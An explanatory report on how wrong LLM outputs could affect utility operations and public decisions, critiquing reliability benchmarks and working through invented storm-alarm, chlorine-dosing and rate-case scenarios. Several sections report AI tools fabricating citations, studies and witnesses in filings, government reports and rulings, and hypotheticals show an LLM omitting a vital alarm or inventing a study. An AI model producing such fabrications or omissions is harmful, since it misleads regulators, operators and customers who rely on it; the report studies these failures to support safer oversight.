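The models did better with text. McGuinness gave them grid models in text files, one with 39 busbars and one with 570, and asked for the total impedance between two points. (Impedance is the counterpart of resistance for alternating current.) In one test, the question didn't mention that the line had two sections. Three models found both and added their impedances correctly. The fourth found the right route but returned only the first section's impedance, which was plausible but too low. All four extracted currents and voltages correctly from the printout of a fault simulation, though one misread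 a fault partway along a line as a fault at a busbar.

McGuinness then asked for the settings of protection relays and supplied a short rule book. One rule set the reach of the relay's fastest zone at 85% of the line's impedance. Another reduced this to 75% where a second circuit runs alongside and affects the measurement. Only two of the four models accounted for the second circuit and used 75%. The other two did not apply the exception, an error a reviewer could miss by checking the answer against the general rule alone.

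One of the errors he describes shows how hard it is to write an answer key. Instrument transformers scale down the voltage and current before they reach the relay. If the voltage transformer divides by VTR and the current transformer by CTR, the relay measures

(V/VTR) ÷ (I/CTR) = (V/I) × CTR/VTR

so an engineer converts the line's impedance to the relay's scale by multiplying it by CTR/VTR. McGuinness writes that one model wrongly multiplied by CTR/VTR when it should have used VTR/CTR. With ratios defined in the usual way, the version he calls wrong is the right one. Either the article swaps the two ratios by mistake, or the tester corrected an answer that was already right. The second possibility would be the more worrying, because the model followed the correction for the rest of the chat. With a current ratio of 1,000 and a voltage ratio of 4,000, the two versions differ by a factor of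 16.

Such test results go out of date quickly. In mid-2024 only one of the models could analyse the grid files, and by the end of the year two more could.

### A reliability index for energy analysis

*Benchmarking Reasoning Reliability in Artificial Intelligence Models for Energy-System Analysis* (Curcio, 2025), a preprint, introduces an Analytical Reliability Index from 0 to 100, meant to measure the quality of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. It gives "GPT-4 / 5" 94.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 93.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.3 and Llama 3 70B 83.1. It treats scores of 90 or more as dependable and scores below 85 as unsuitable for independent analysis. These scores look much better than EPRI's, but they come from a far narrower and weaker test.

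Each model answered about 100 prompts, all on the economics of hydrogen. The prompts fall into eight cases, which run from simple arithmetic to false premises. For each case, the score combines five measures:

S = 0.30A + 0.30R + 0.20U + 0.15P + 0.05T

A is accuracy, R the soundness of the reasoning, U the handling of uncertainty, P the correct use of policy rules, and T whether the output is complete and in the required format. The index is a weighted average of the cases. But the preprint lists only seven weights for its eight cases, and they add up to 1.35 instead of the stated 1. With those weights, a model that got everything right on the seven weighted cases would score 135 out of 100. The published scores can't have come from the formula as printed, and nobody can recalculate them without the real weights.

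The expected answers are also inconsistent. One prompt gives a hydrogen cost of $3 per kilogram, lets the electricity price vary by 20% either way, and asks for a 90% range. The expected answer is $2.40 to $3.60, which varies the whole cost by 20%. But in the answer key for another prompt, electricity makes up only about 60% of the cost. The cost should then vary by 12%, from $2.64 to $3.36, so a model that applied the 60% share to the first prompt would not match the expected range.

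The uncertainty measure can reward overconfidence. It multiplies coverage, the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value, by one minus the width of the range. A model whose 90% ranges have a width of 0.15 and contain the true value 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. An overconfident model whose 90% ranges have a width of 0.02 and contain the true value only 80% of the time scores higher, at 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784.

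Other researchers would also struggle to repeat the runs, partly because "GPT-4 / 5" doesn't identify a single model. Curcio says the prompts and scoring scripts are public but gives no address for them, and says logs record the model versions but doesn't list them. The preprint compares the leading models' variation with that of human analysts but describes no test with human analysts. It reports statistical checks, including 1,000 resamplings of the results, but resampling can't correct a faulty answer key or show which model was tested.

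The false-premise case is still a good idea, because staff under time pressure could easily write such a prompt and EPRI's headline scores don't show how a model would respond. In one prompt, the user asserts that a hydrogen project may sell its renewable-energy certificates and keep its eligibility for a US tax credit, and asks the model to "confirm this quickly so we can proceed". The model should reject the premise. Llama 3 scored 0.70 for resisting this kind of pressure, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4 / 5. Curcio also reports that GPT-4 / 5 and Claude never made up a number or a reference in this case. With 20 prompts at most, though, the true failure rate could still be above 10%.

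### Setting these scores beside general hallucination rates

General tests of hallucination seem to offer a shortcut, since a utility could look up a model's published rate and expect something similar from its own tool. The rate depends heavily on what the testers divide by. The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025, for example, give three different rates for each of the two OpenAI models they compared:

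| What the rate measures | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 21% | 77% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

The first rate is how often a user who asks a question gets a false answer. The second is how often an answer is false once the model has given one. The third is how often the model answers when abstaining would have been better. GPT-5-mini looks far safer than o4-mini by the first rate, but by the second, more than half of its answers are still wrong. If a report doesn't give the denominator, "the hallucination rate" could mean any of the three.

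In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Pro got about 28% of the SimpleQA questions wrong. In EPRI's table, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 36 points short of full marks on open questions. These figures don't show that the newer model is better on power engineering, or that engineering is harder than trivia, because the two tests use different questions and scoring. EPRI's test allowed web search, and its score is weighted towards hard questions and may count an incomplete answer as a failure. The SimpleQA figure counts only wrong answers.

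Other tests give the model a document and check only whether the summary is faithful to that document, so a summary of an outdated document can still pass. Longer summaries are also more likely to contain an error. If 2% of the individual claims in a model's summaries are false, and the errors are independent, about 33% of summaries with 20 claims will contain at least one false claim. For the same summaries, one tester could report a 2% error rate by counting claims and another could report 33% by counting summaries with any error.

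## How could a wrong output lead to a wrong operational decision?

A wrong output does the most damage when it influences a decision about physical plant and nobody catches the error first. How likely this is depends on where utilities use LLMs. So far, most of the AI used close to grid equipment is not LLM-based.

### How close LLMs are to the plant

ERCOT runs the grid that carries about 90% of the electric load in Texas. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that ERCOT had already built, one for the charge left in the grid's batteries and one for large customers with flexible demand. Both use conventional machine learning, such as averages over many decision trees. Another tool, still in development in August 2025, looks for errors in the data behind real-time prices. None of these is an LLM, although the pricing tool uses some methods from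 the same family of neural networks as LLMs.

Other grid operations show much the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a talk for the regional reliability body Texas RE, lists real operational uses: drone inspection of power lines, demand forecasting, live ratings of how much current a line can carry, and satellite monitoring of trees. These systems predict numbers or sort images and measurements into categories. The trade publication Utility Dive describes software inside smart meters that reads raw electrical data 32,000 times a second, far faster than any LLM produces text.

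ERCOT discusses LLMs only as a possibility. Its proposed uses include answering staff questions about equipment, operating guidelines and maintenance schedules, and using live grid measurements to recommend emergency actions. Those actions include load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Yet ERCOT also warns that LLMs' probabilistic nature and limited input length make them less reliable in critical applications. By ERCOT's own assessment, then, LLMs would be least trustworthy when giving emergency advice. ERCOT proposes pairing them with governance and expert oversight, but an expert has far less time to check advice in the last minutes before a blackout than to check a maintenance schedule.

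Researchers have gone further than grid operators in applying LLMs to operational decisions. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, describes its report on a system called eGridGPT as the first research effort to apply LLMs to decisions in a grid control room. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* shows an eGridGPT alarm dashboard that runs an AI model on the control room's premises. An operator may use such a dashboard to decide which switch to operate, though the dashboard can't operate the switch itself. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a briefing from an international network of grid operators, describes custom assistants that help staff with company policies and desk procedures. At that time, decision support for operations was still a subject for research.

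Yu mentions Project Volta, the control-room AI work of Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, but does not specify what kind of AI it involves. She also writes that autonomous grid operation is neither mature nor common anywhere in the world. In California, the grid operator CAISO contributed to a 2026 conference panel on field experience with generative AI and AI agents, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by OATI, a supplier in this market that organised the panel. CAISO's participation suggests that it has tried such tools, but is not evidence that any of them advises on which power stations should run.

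Utility Dive reports that PG&E uses generative AI from Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon nuclear station. Its source for this is Patrick White of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, not PG&E, and the article doesn't specify what staff do with the software. If they use it to find procedures, an error can affect the plant only after someone reads the procedure and carries it out. The danger would be that the software returns a superseded procedure, or one for the station's other reactor, and staff follow it.

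*AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026), an opinion column that draws on interviews with suppliers, describes a maintenance-planning platform used for a nuclear station. The software company GlobalLogic built it by linking a realistic digital model of the station to user guides and maintenance procedures, so that staff in different countries could plan work together. Knuckey calls the platform's operations management "AI-powered" but doesn't make clear whether an LLM writes any of the advice.

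GlobalLogic's demonstration of a digital substation, still in development, comes closer to switching. An operator told the software to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment but cannot safely interrupt a large current. The software left it closed and replied that a circuit breaker had to open first. It had derived this rule from the utility's written operating procedure, without an engineer programming it.

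This result is impressive, but a rule that software extracts from a document should not replace an interlock, the wiring or fixed logic that physically blocks a forbidden switching step. Engineers design and test an interlock for a particular piece of equipment. An extracted rule works only if the document is current and the software has extracted the rule correctly. If the software missed an exception in a footnote to the procedure, the operator would get no warning.

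GlobalLogic reports mixed results from simpler tools, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells an alternative. Its employee Yuriy Yuzifovich told Knuckey that retrieval tools are right most of the time but give no sign when they are wrong. His colleague Malcolm Hay described many utility trials as "kind of 'meh'". Knuckey adds that the efficiency argument fails if a person has to verify every output. A utility that bought a tool to save time therefore has a reason to check its outputs less.

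### An alarm missing from a storm summary

The following case is invented, but the equipment is ordinary. At 02:10 on a stormy night, a tree brings down a wire on Line 12, which supplies 3,000 rural customers. A protection relay detects the current surge and opens the line's circuit breaker in about a tenth of a second. Two minutes later, lightning disables an upstream transformer, and 30 other breakers open automatically because they have lost their supply. By 02:18, automatic switching has restored the supply through another transformer. The control room has received 400 alarms.

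An LLM condenses the alarms into two sentences: "31 breakers opened on loss of supply. Supply restored at 02:18." This is correct for 30 of the breakers. For the other, on Line 12, the summary leaves out the relay's alarm, which is the only one that shows a fault on the line.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 02:20 | The summary omits the relay alarm for Line 12. | A separate list of relay alarms, compiled by fixed rules |
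| Acceptance, 02:22 | The operator assumes that all 31 lines are healthy. | A second operator who reads the original alarms |
| Decision, 02:24 | The operator plans to close all 31 breakers and tries the plan on a computer model of the network. | A network model that receives the relay's fault record |
| Command, 02:26 | The operator sends the command to close Line 12's breaker. | An interlock or lockout that keeps the breaker open |
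| Consequence, 02:26 | The breaker closes and current flows into the fallen wire. | The protection relay, which opens the breaker again |

The summary would score 399 out of 400 if judged by the number of alarms it handled correctly. Dziho gives a small example of the same problem, using a conventional classifier instead of an LLM. The classifier sorted 45 points on a test network into those with normal voltage and those at risk. It got 38 right, or 84%, but missed 5 of the 21 at-risk points, or 24%. (His slide gives the "missed event rate" as 76%, which is actually the share it caught.) A utility choosing an alarm tool should ask what share of protection alarms it misses, because a few missed alarms barely change overall accuracy when there are hundreds of routine messages.

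The second operator is an independent check only if she looks at the original alarms. If both operators rely only on the summary, her agreement adds no information about Line 12. She also needs enough time to check the alarms, and staff who have found the tool right all winter may see little reason to do so.

A network model calculates the currents and voltages that a switching plan would produce, so it can show that closing a breaker would overload a transformer. But it represents Line 12 as intact unless someone enters the fault or the model receives the relay's record directly. Suppose the relay measured 4.8 ohms of reactance (an electrical quantity that increases with line length) between the substation and the fault. If the line has 0.4 ohms of reactance per kilometre, the fault is 4.8/0.4 = 12 km away. Software that receives this measurement can mark the line as faulted and reject the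 plan, even if the summary omitted the fault.

Whether an interlock would help depends on what it monitors. A common type stops a breaker from closing onto a line that a crew has earthed for repairs. A fallen tree changes no switch position, so that interlock would let the command through. A lockout would be more useful, because it holds the breaker open after a relay trip until someone resets the lockout. The operator would have reason to ask why Line 12 needs a reset when the other 30 lines do not. But staff who reset lockouts dozens of times on a bad night may do it without asking why.

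The relay is the most independent of these barriers because it measures the current itself. However, it acts only after the wire has become live, and a shock lasting even a tenth of a second could kill someone clearing the tree. The relay may also fail to act. The wire may have carried a very large current when it first fell against the tree, but it may now be lying on dry tarmac. If only 20 amps now flow into the road and the relay is set to trip at 60, the breaker stays closed and the wire stays live.

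Rough numbers show why independence matters. Suppose that the second operator would catch 80% of such errors, the network model 50% and the lockout 70%. If they fail independently, the share of errors that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03

or 3 in 100. Now suppose that the second operator reads the LLM's summary and the network model takes the line's status from it. Neither can catch the omission, and only the lockout remains. The share that gets through rises to 30 in 100, although the utility would still list the same three safeguards.

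### A dosing limit from an old procedure

Errors at a water-treatment works often develop more slowly. In another invented case, a works adds chlorine to kill germs. Its 2021 procedure allowed a dose of up to 3.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). In 2025, the company lowered the limit to 2.0 mg/L because a new pipe had shortened the water's journey to the nearest customers, leaving less time for the chlorine to decay. After heavy rain, an operator asks a retrieval tool for the maximum dose. The tool returns 3.0 mg/L from the 2021 procedure, and the operator raises the dose to 2.8 mg/L.

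The works treats 10 million litres a day, so it is now adding 28 kg of chlorine a day when the current limit allows 20 kg. Impurities in the water use up 1.2 mg/L of the chlorine, which leaves 1.6 mg/L in the treated water, twice the 0.8 mg/L that would remain at the current limit.

Two devices could stop the error. The dosing pump's controller may have a fixed maximum, and an analyser at the outlet measures the chlorine that remains. The analyser is a strong safeguard because it would detect the excess whether it came from an LLM, a misreading or a faulty pump. But it raises an alarm only at a level that someone has chosen. Under the 2021 limit, up to 1.8 mg/L could remain in normal operation, so an engineer might have set the alarm at 2.0 mg/L. If nobody changed that setting in 2025, water at 1.6 mg/L would not trigger the alarm. The controller's maximum may also date from 2021. Three apparently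 separate safeguards would then fail because the company had not replaced an old number everywhere it appeared.

The operator in this case has hours to notice the mistake, since the treated water collects in a tank before it leaves the works. Too much chlorine also gives the water a taste that customers report. An outdated minimum dose would be more dangerous, because too little chlorine can leave germs alive in water that looks and tastes normal. The usual laboratory cultures take about a day to detect them.

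Out-of-date documents are a problem for any tool of this kind. Knuckey explains that utilities must isolate their data from outside systems for cyber security, so a transformer manual on the manufacturer's website has to be copied into a secure system. When the manufacturer revises the manual, someone at the utility has to replace the copy. At a 70-year-old substation, staff would also have to digitise decades of paper records, including electricians' handwritten notes, and work out which still apply.

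### What makes the same error more dangerous

Time is the most obvious difference between the two cases. The storm operator had six minutes between the summary and the command, and several of the possible checks would have taken longer. People are also tired when such decisions have to be quick. Knuckey reports that one utility at a workshop on storm restoration described its line workers doing 16-hour shifts after a major event. Operators are most drawn to a summary in these conditions, because nobody has time to read 400 alarms, but they are also least likely to find its errors.

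It also matters whether staff can undo the effects of an action. If a tool sends a repair crew to the wrong end of a line, the crew loses an hour and drives to the other end. If an operator wrongly closes a breaker on a tool's advice, they can reopen it in a second, but that does not help anyone the live wire has already injured. A utility can therefore let a tool suggest which line to inspect first, but require direct evidence from the relay or a crew before anyone re-energises the line.

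Some decisions, such as a repair plan based on a summary of maintenance records, have no check like the relay or the chlorine analyser. The records may also be poor. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and difficult to access, and Dziho says that abundant clean data is "almost never the case". An LLM's fluent summary of such records can hide the gaps in them.

Using one model at many sites adds another risk, because its errors can coincide. Suppose ten control rooms each use an alarm tool with a 1% chance of omitting a vital alarm in a given storm. An average of 0.1 control rooms per storm will have an omission, whether the tools fail independently or all share one flaw. But the chance that three or more have an omission in the same storm is about 1 in 9,000 if the tools fail independently, and 1 in 100 if a single flaw affects all ten together. Grid operators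 generally plan to withstand the loss of one large item of equipment, and sometimes two, so several simultaneous mistakes could do far more harm than the same number spread over a decade.

Real tools would fall between these extremes, since each site has its own alarms and documents. A supplier's update could still change the behaviour of all ten at once. Yuzifovich's proposed remedy for unreliable AI, always giving the same answer to the same question, does not remove this danger. If the answer is wrong, every site gets the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

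### What NERC has published

In November 2024, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued a white paper on AI in real-time operations. Its broader risk reviews since then have also covered AI, with more attention to attackers than to faulty advice. NERC's *RISC ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025), approved that July, predicts that AI will benefit grid engineering and operation but will probably also give bad actors another means of attack. The report also covers AI as a source of electricity demand, because data centres are growing faster than planners can confidently forecast.

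In January 2026, NERC released a roadmap for its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cyber and physical security. According to Georgoulis, in *CIP Roadmap*, NERC compiled a register of risks and considered which changes to the standards would reduce them. A survey ranking those risks, reported in Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026), placed "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Capabilities" 18th of 21, seven places below the use of drones as weapons. A low rank is understandable while few such tools influence operations. The category also covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes failures like the storm case, in which nobody attacked the alarm tool and perfect cyber security would not have restored the missing alarm.

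Dziho reports that Texas RE's regional assessment classes AI as a "moderate risk element", and he lists algorithmic errors and data problems alongside cyber attacks, misuse and the growth in demand from AI. Because the rating combines all of these, it gives little indication of how seriously Texas RE takes wrong outputs. Dziho advises that AI should not replace engineers or operators, and that people should review its recommendations.

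ERCOT says that information nobody used to consider sensitive may need more security and backup once people use it to make critical decisions. The same reasoning applies to an LLM. A utility may approve LLM alarm summaries as a convenience for the morning meeting, and a year later operators may be switching lines based on them. A missing alarm would then be much more dangerous, even though the software had not changed.

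### The record of incidents

As of October 2026, no public report appears to confirm that an LLM's output contributed to an outage, injury or unsafe action at a utility. This is only slightly reassuring, because LLMs have had few opportunities to cause an operational accident. Most of the uses described above are proposals, trials or document tools.

The records of an accident might also not show that the tool played a part. In the storm case, investigators would find that an operator closed a breaker onto a faulted line even though the alarm list contained a clear warning. Unless they asked what she had read and the utility had saved the summary, they could reasonably attribute the accident to operator error. Near misses are even easier to overlook. If the relay reopened the breaker and nobody was hurt, the log would show only a failed attempt to restore a line, which is common during storms.

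Some errors go unnoticed for a long time. ERCOT says that mistakes in its real-time market prices, mostly caused by faulty input data, could go undetected for over six months under the rule-based checks it was using in 2025. A dedicated team checks those prices, whereas a maintenance summary may have only one reader.

Even a complete record would show that unsafe actions are rare only if the tool had been used many times. If the true rate of unsafe actions is p, the chance of seeing none in N summaries is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So 10,000 summaries without an unsafe action would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If only one unsafe action in ten led to a report that mentioned the tool, 10,000 summaries without such a report would show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At 20 summaries a day, that would allow an unsafe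 action roughly every 17 days. To make even this rough estimate, a utility needs to count how many summaries its staff use, as well as accidents.

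## How have wrong outputs affected official decisions and advice to the public?

Errors are easier to find in official documents than in control rooms, because anyone can look up a published reference. Since May 2025, readers have found invented or faulty sources in documents written by or for public bodies in the United States, Australia, Canada, South Africa and the European Union. Most of these discoveries led to a corrected document but no apparent change in any decision. In a few cases, mostly in US courts, a judge withdrew a ruling or blocked a policy. These cases come from outside utility regulation, but utility regulators also rely on filings, public comments and cited evidence.

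### Where an LLM can enter a regulator's decision

The *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence* of the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, a US state regulator, has been in force since September 2025. It includes sample statements that staff can adapt to disclose their use of AI. The samples cover drafting a list of issues from a company's initial filing, summarising comments for a first draft, and making a chart from data in the record. They indicate what the commission thinks staff may do with AI, not how often staff do it.

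In a hypothetical case, a gas company asks a commission to let it charge customers for replacing 300 km of old iron pipe at $400,000 per km, but an appendix to the application lists only 240 km. An LLM drafts the list of issues from the application's summary and misses the discrepancy. If the staff miss it too, nobody asks about the other 60 km, and customers may pay $24 million for work that the company doesn't plan to do.

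The company also wants to raise its fixed monthly charge, and 1,200 people send comments. Thirty of them, tenants in small flats, point out that a fixed charge takes a larger share of a small bill. The LLM sorts their comments under "general opposition to higher bills", and the commissioners never learn of the objection. Staff then ask the LLM to draft the reasons for the decision. It writes that the commission weighed the effect on small households and found it modest, and it cites a study that does not exist. A reader who doubts the study can look for it, but only someone who has read the comments and followed the commissioners' discussion could know that nobody weighed the tenants' objection.

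The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission requires the lead analyst on a case to read every comment and not rely on AI summaries, which it warns may omit a perspective or unfairly favour some positions. This protects the decision from those errors but gives up much of the time a summary would save.

The commission also requires staff who use AI on a case to work in a closed workspace that excludes web content and holds only documents filed in that case, because the commission may base its decisions only on filed information. The AI's answers generally don't have to go on file, on the reasoning that they should contain nothing new. This reasoning fails when the model invents a study or figure, because the invention is new information. The policy makes staff responsible for checking, but if they miss the error, the companies and consumer groups in the case may never see the answer that misled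 the analyst, and so could not correct it.

### False evidence in filings

Errors can also reach regulators through outside submissions. Minnesota PUC's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* for parties and the public requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a submission to make a good-faith effort to ensure that its facts are true and its legal claims are justified. They should also identify the AI-generated content.

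The Ontario Energy Board (OEB), which regulates the Canadian province's electricity and gas, has been more specific about the check. O'Leary (2025) explains in *OEB Updates Rules to Address Generative AI in Regulatory Filings* that since December 2025, a party that uses generative AI to write part of a filing has had to disclose this and confirm that it verified that part without generative AI. The same duties apply to people who send letters of comment. A company can ask an engineer to check a draft, but a householder who asked a chatbot to explain a 400-page rate application may have no practical way to check the answer.

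The Ontario Energy Board's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Practice and Procedure* would have required parties to disclose any use of an AI system in preparing a filing. The final rules cover only content that generative AI produced for the proceeding, and exempt material that a company prepared for another purpose, such as emails and board minutes. An inspection summary that an LLM drafted for a company's own managers might therefore enter a rate case without any disclosure that AI was used. O'Leary considers it debatable whether the exemption covers material that a company could foresee filing, and advises companies to disclose such material.

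The Los Angeles Times' *AI hallucinated case law in insurance company's filings* (2026) reports that lawyers for State Farm, a regulated insurer, cited several non-existent cases in a court dispute over a house fire. One was a supposed 1996 California Supreme Court decision involving the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, although the dispute was not a utility case. State Farm's lawyer had used a specialised legal AI tool without checking its citations. The homeowner's lawyer found the errors, and State Farm's lawyer accepted responsibility and apologised to the court.

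Mastagni Law's *A Cautionary Tale From PERB* (2025) describes a labour dispute at California State University in which an administrative judge struck the employer's brief from the record because it contained fabricated citations and quotations. Striking a brief removes its sound arguments along with its false ones. If a consumer group lost its brief this way in a rate case, the commission would hear fewer arguments against the price rise, and customers who had nothing to do with the brief could pay more.

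Other public tribunals have had the same problem. The California Courts Newsroom's *California Tax Tribunal Mulls AI Rules as Fake Citations Surface* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Tax Appeals first addressed fictitious citations in July 2026. Charlotin's database of legal decisions about such citations lists three fabricated cases that a lawyer put before the Calgary Assessment Review Board in 2024. The entry marks AI use as "implied", meaning that the decision suggested AI had been used but did not say so directly.

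Invented facts can be harder to find than invented law. According to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, New Mexico's highest court said that a brief in a murder appeal contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. A similar error in a rate case might be a quotation from an engineer who never testified. Checking a legal database would not catch it, so someone would have to search the hearing transcript.

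### Reports and policies with invented sources

Governments have published similar errors or paid consultants for reports that contained them. The news site iAfrica describes five cases, three of which also appear in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026). ENISA, in the second row, is the European Union's cyber security agency.

| Document | Errors found | Evidence of AI use | Known result |
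|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft national AI policy, 2026 | At least 6 of 67 references were fabricated | The responsible minister called it the most plausible explanation | The government withdrew the draft |
| ENISA threat report, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect | ENISA admitted it | ENISA issued a revised version |
| US government report on children's health, 2025 | Some studies did not exist, and others had the wrong authors or journals | Dozens of footnotes carried a marker associated with ChatGPT | The government published a revised version within hours |
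| Deloitte report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | Some references were false, and academics also alleged fabricated quotations | Deloitte confirmed it | Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its A$440,000 fee |
| Deloitte health-care report for Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | A 526-page report included fake citations | News reports attributed the citations to generative AI | Deloitte corrected the report |

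South Africa's draft policy is the only one of the five cases in which the errors are known to have stopped an official process. Because the policy was still a draft, withdrawing it delayed a decision rather than overturning one. The fabricated references made up about 9% of its bibliography. ENISA had more faulty references, 26, but they made up a smaller share, about 5%. George describes them as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous", so some may be ordinary mistakes. The revised version corrected only some of the links.

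Neither percentage measures how much damage the errors did. A false footnote for background history could be removed without affecting a policy, but a single false footnote for the safe level of a chemical could change the policy's main rule. To judge a case, a reader has to find the claim each false reference supports and check what other evidence there is for it.

It is hard to tell whether false references influenced the conclusions of the US report on children's health. Some of the studies it cited never existed, so the errors were not just "formatting issues", as the White House press secretary called them. But George goes further than the evidence in writing that the ENISA, South African and US documents were "built partly on research that did not exist". The marker in the US report's footnotes suggests that ChatGPT supplied some of the links, but it doesn't show that the conclusions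 came from those sources. The conclusions may have been reached before anyone asked for references to support them. In that case, deleting the false references would leave the policy unchanged but show how little evidence supported it.

Deloitte's refund settled a dispute about the quality of work that the Australian government had bought. The refund did not change employment policy, and the corrected Canadian report is not evidence of a change in health care. However, iAfrica reports that the Canadian government changed its purchasing rules and now requires bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI. Such disclosure could matter to a utility regulator that hires consultants to review a company's investment plan. If the regulator relies on a false reference in the consultants' report, the error becomes part of the reasons for its decision.

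A citation can also be wrong when the work it cites exists. George cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of GPT-4's citations were entirely fabricated and 24% of the real ones had substantive errors. Out of 100 citations, that is 18 fabrications and about 20 real works cited with substantive errors, so a checker who confirmed only that each work existed would miss slightly more than half of the faulty citations. GPT-4 is an old model, but in a 2025 experiment the later GPT-4o still fabricated about one citation in five, and it did worse on specialised topics than on well-known ones. Much of the evidence in a rate case is specialised, such as how quickly iron gas pipes corrode in clay. A model with access to a library or the web should do better.

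### The US ruling on teen pregnancy grants

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Programmes would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions when healthy. HHS also cancelled funding for more than 50 existing programmes, as Langreo (2026) reports. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

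On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper ruled that the new policy was probably unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 61-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) discusses HHS's citations in a few lines. Cooper wrote that the department's notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for. He relied on a declaration by Kate Talmor, filed with the plaintiffs' motion, which reported that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be made up, and three had titles similar to those of real articles in other journals.

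The judge called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that HHS had used AI. A careless researcher might also attach the wrong journal to a real title, although carelessness would not explain two invented articles. The judge did not need to decide whether HHS had used AI, because the law required it to explain its policy reasonably, and a false citation is equally inadequate as an explanation whether a person or an AI wrote it.

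US courts can set aside a federal agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be a product of expertise. The judge found that HHS had probably made several such errors. It had banned content that "normalizes" teenage sexual activity without defining the term, offered no evidence for requiring abstinence teaching everywhere, and failed to acknowledge how far its new policy departed from the old one.

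The false citations supported only the objection to the body literacy requirement, and the judge had other grounds even for that. Congress reserved 75% of the grant money for repeating programmes that had already proved effective, and HHS reported a near absence of standards for teaching body literacy. The policy would therefore probably have failed even without the false citations, which mainly weakened HHS's already thin evidence for that requirement.

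The ruling, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), is also temporary and blocks the policy only until the court reaches a final decision. It does not restore the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams, because the judge was unsure whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had power over them. HealthDay's headline, *Grants Spared for Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources* (2026), is therefore misleading about the money, and it also presents as a finding what the judge qualified with the word "appear".

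The same legal test applies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas in the United States. The opinion cites a case against FERC for the rule that a court may not substitute its own judgment for an agency's. If FERC's staff used an LLM that left out a serious objection, as with the tenants' comments in the gas case, the company or group that raised it could argue that FERC had ignored an important aspect of the problem. State commissions and regulators in other countries follow their own laws, but many also have to give reasons for their decisions.

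An agency may also struggle to repair such a decision. At the hearing, HHS's lawyer tried to soften the new requirements, for example by saying that not all programmes had to cover body literacy. The judge refused to consider this, because a court reviews the reasons that the agency gave when it acted. By the same logic, a regulator that discovered a false study during an appeal could not simply have its lawyers supply a real one. The US government replaced its report on children's health within a few hours, but a regulator would probably have to reopen its decision. In a rate case, that could leave the company and its customers unsure of the price for months.

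### Rulings withdrawn and rulings left standing

Some errors have appeared in the decisions themselves. Fox News reports that two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers alerted them to inaccurate case details or apparently invented quotations. The errors suggested AI use but did not prove it. One of the judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities fraud case, and his withdrawal reopened that question. George mentions another US order that relied on non-existent cases and that an appeal court later cancelled.

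A false citation doesn't always undo a decision, though. In a dispute over visits to a pet, a San Diego family court commissioner approved an order that contained fabricated citations, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). The appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases and warned judges to verify authorities before they sign. The fabricated citations did not help the man who appealed, AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* explains, because his own lawyer had drafted the order with the fake citations and an appeal court ordinarily ignores objections that a party could have raised in the lower court but didn't.

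A utility commission could make the same mistake as the commissioner if it copied its reasons from a company's draft. A consumer group opposing the company might then have to find the false citation while the case was still open. If the group found it a year later, the commission might correct the document but leave the price unchanged.

### Wrong advice to customers

Many people read a rate decision, and some of them are paid to find its mistakes. But when a customer asks a supplier's chatbot about a bill, usually only the customer reads the answer, and they asked because they don't know the rule. They may discover the error only when they act on the advice and have their claim rejected.

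*How Adjudicators Can Handle AI Submissions That Include Hallucinations* (Schumacher, 2025) discusses a worker who asked a Canadian workers' compensation tribunal to accept a late complaint. The deputy registrar noticed problems with the submission, including with the policy it cited. The case shows how a hallucination can enter a formal claim about someone's rights, whichever tool the worker used. Someone who believes that a non-existent exception applies may also miss a good argument, because they have little reason to look for a real exception.

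A wrong answer to even a simple billing question can cost a utility customer a lot of money. In an invented case, a supplier's licence forbids it to charge for energy that a household used more than 12 months ago. After a meter fault, a customer receives a bill for £1,300, covering 20 months at £65 a month. Eight of those months are too old to charge for, so the customer owes only £780. The customer asks the supplier's chatbot, gets the answer that the whole bill is payable, and pays £520 too much.

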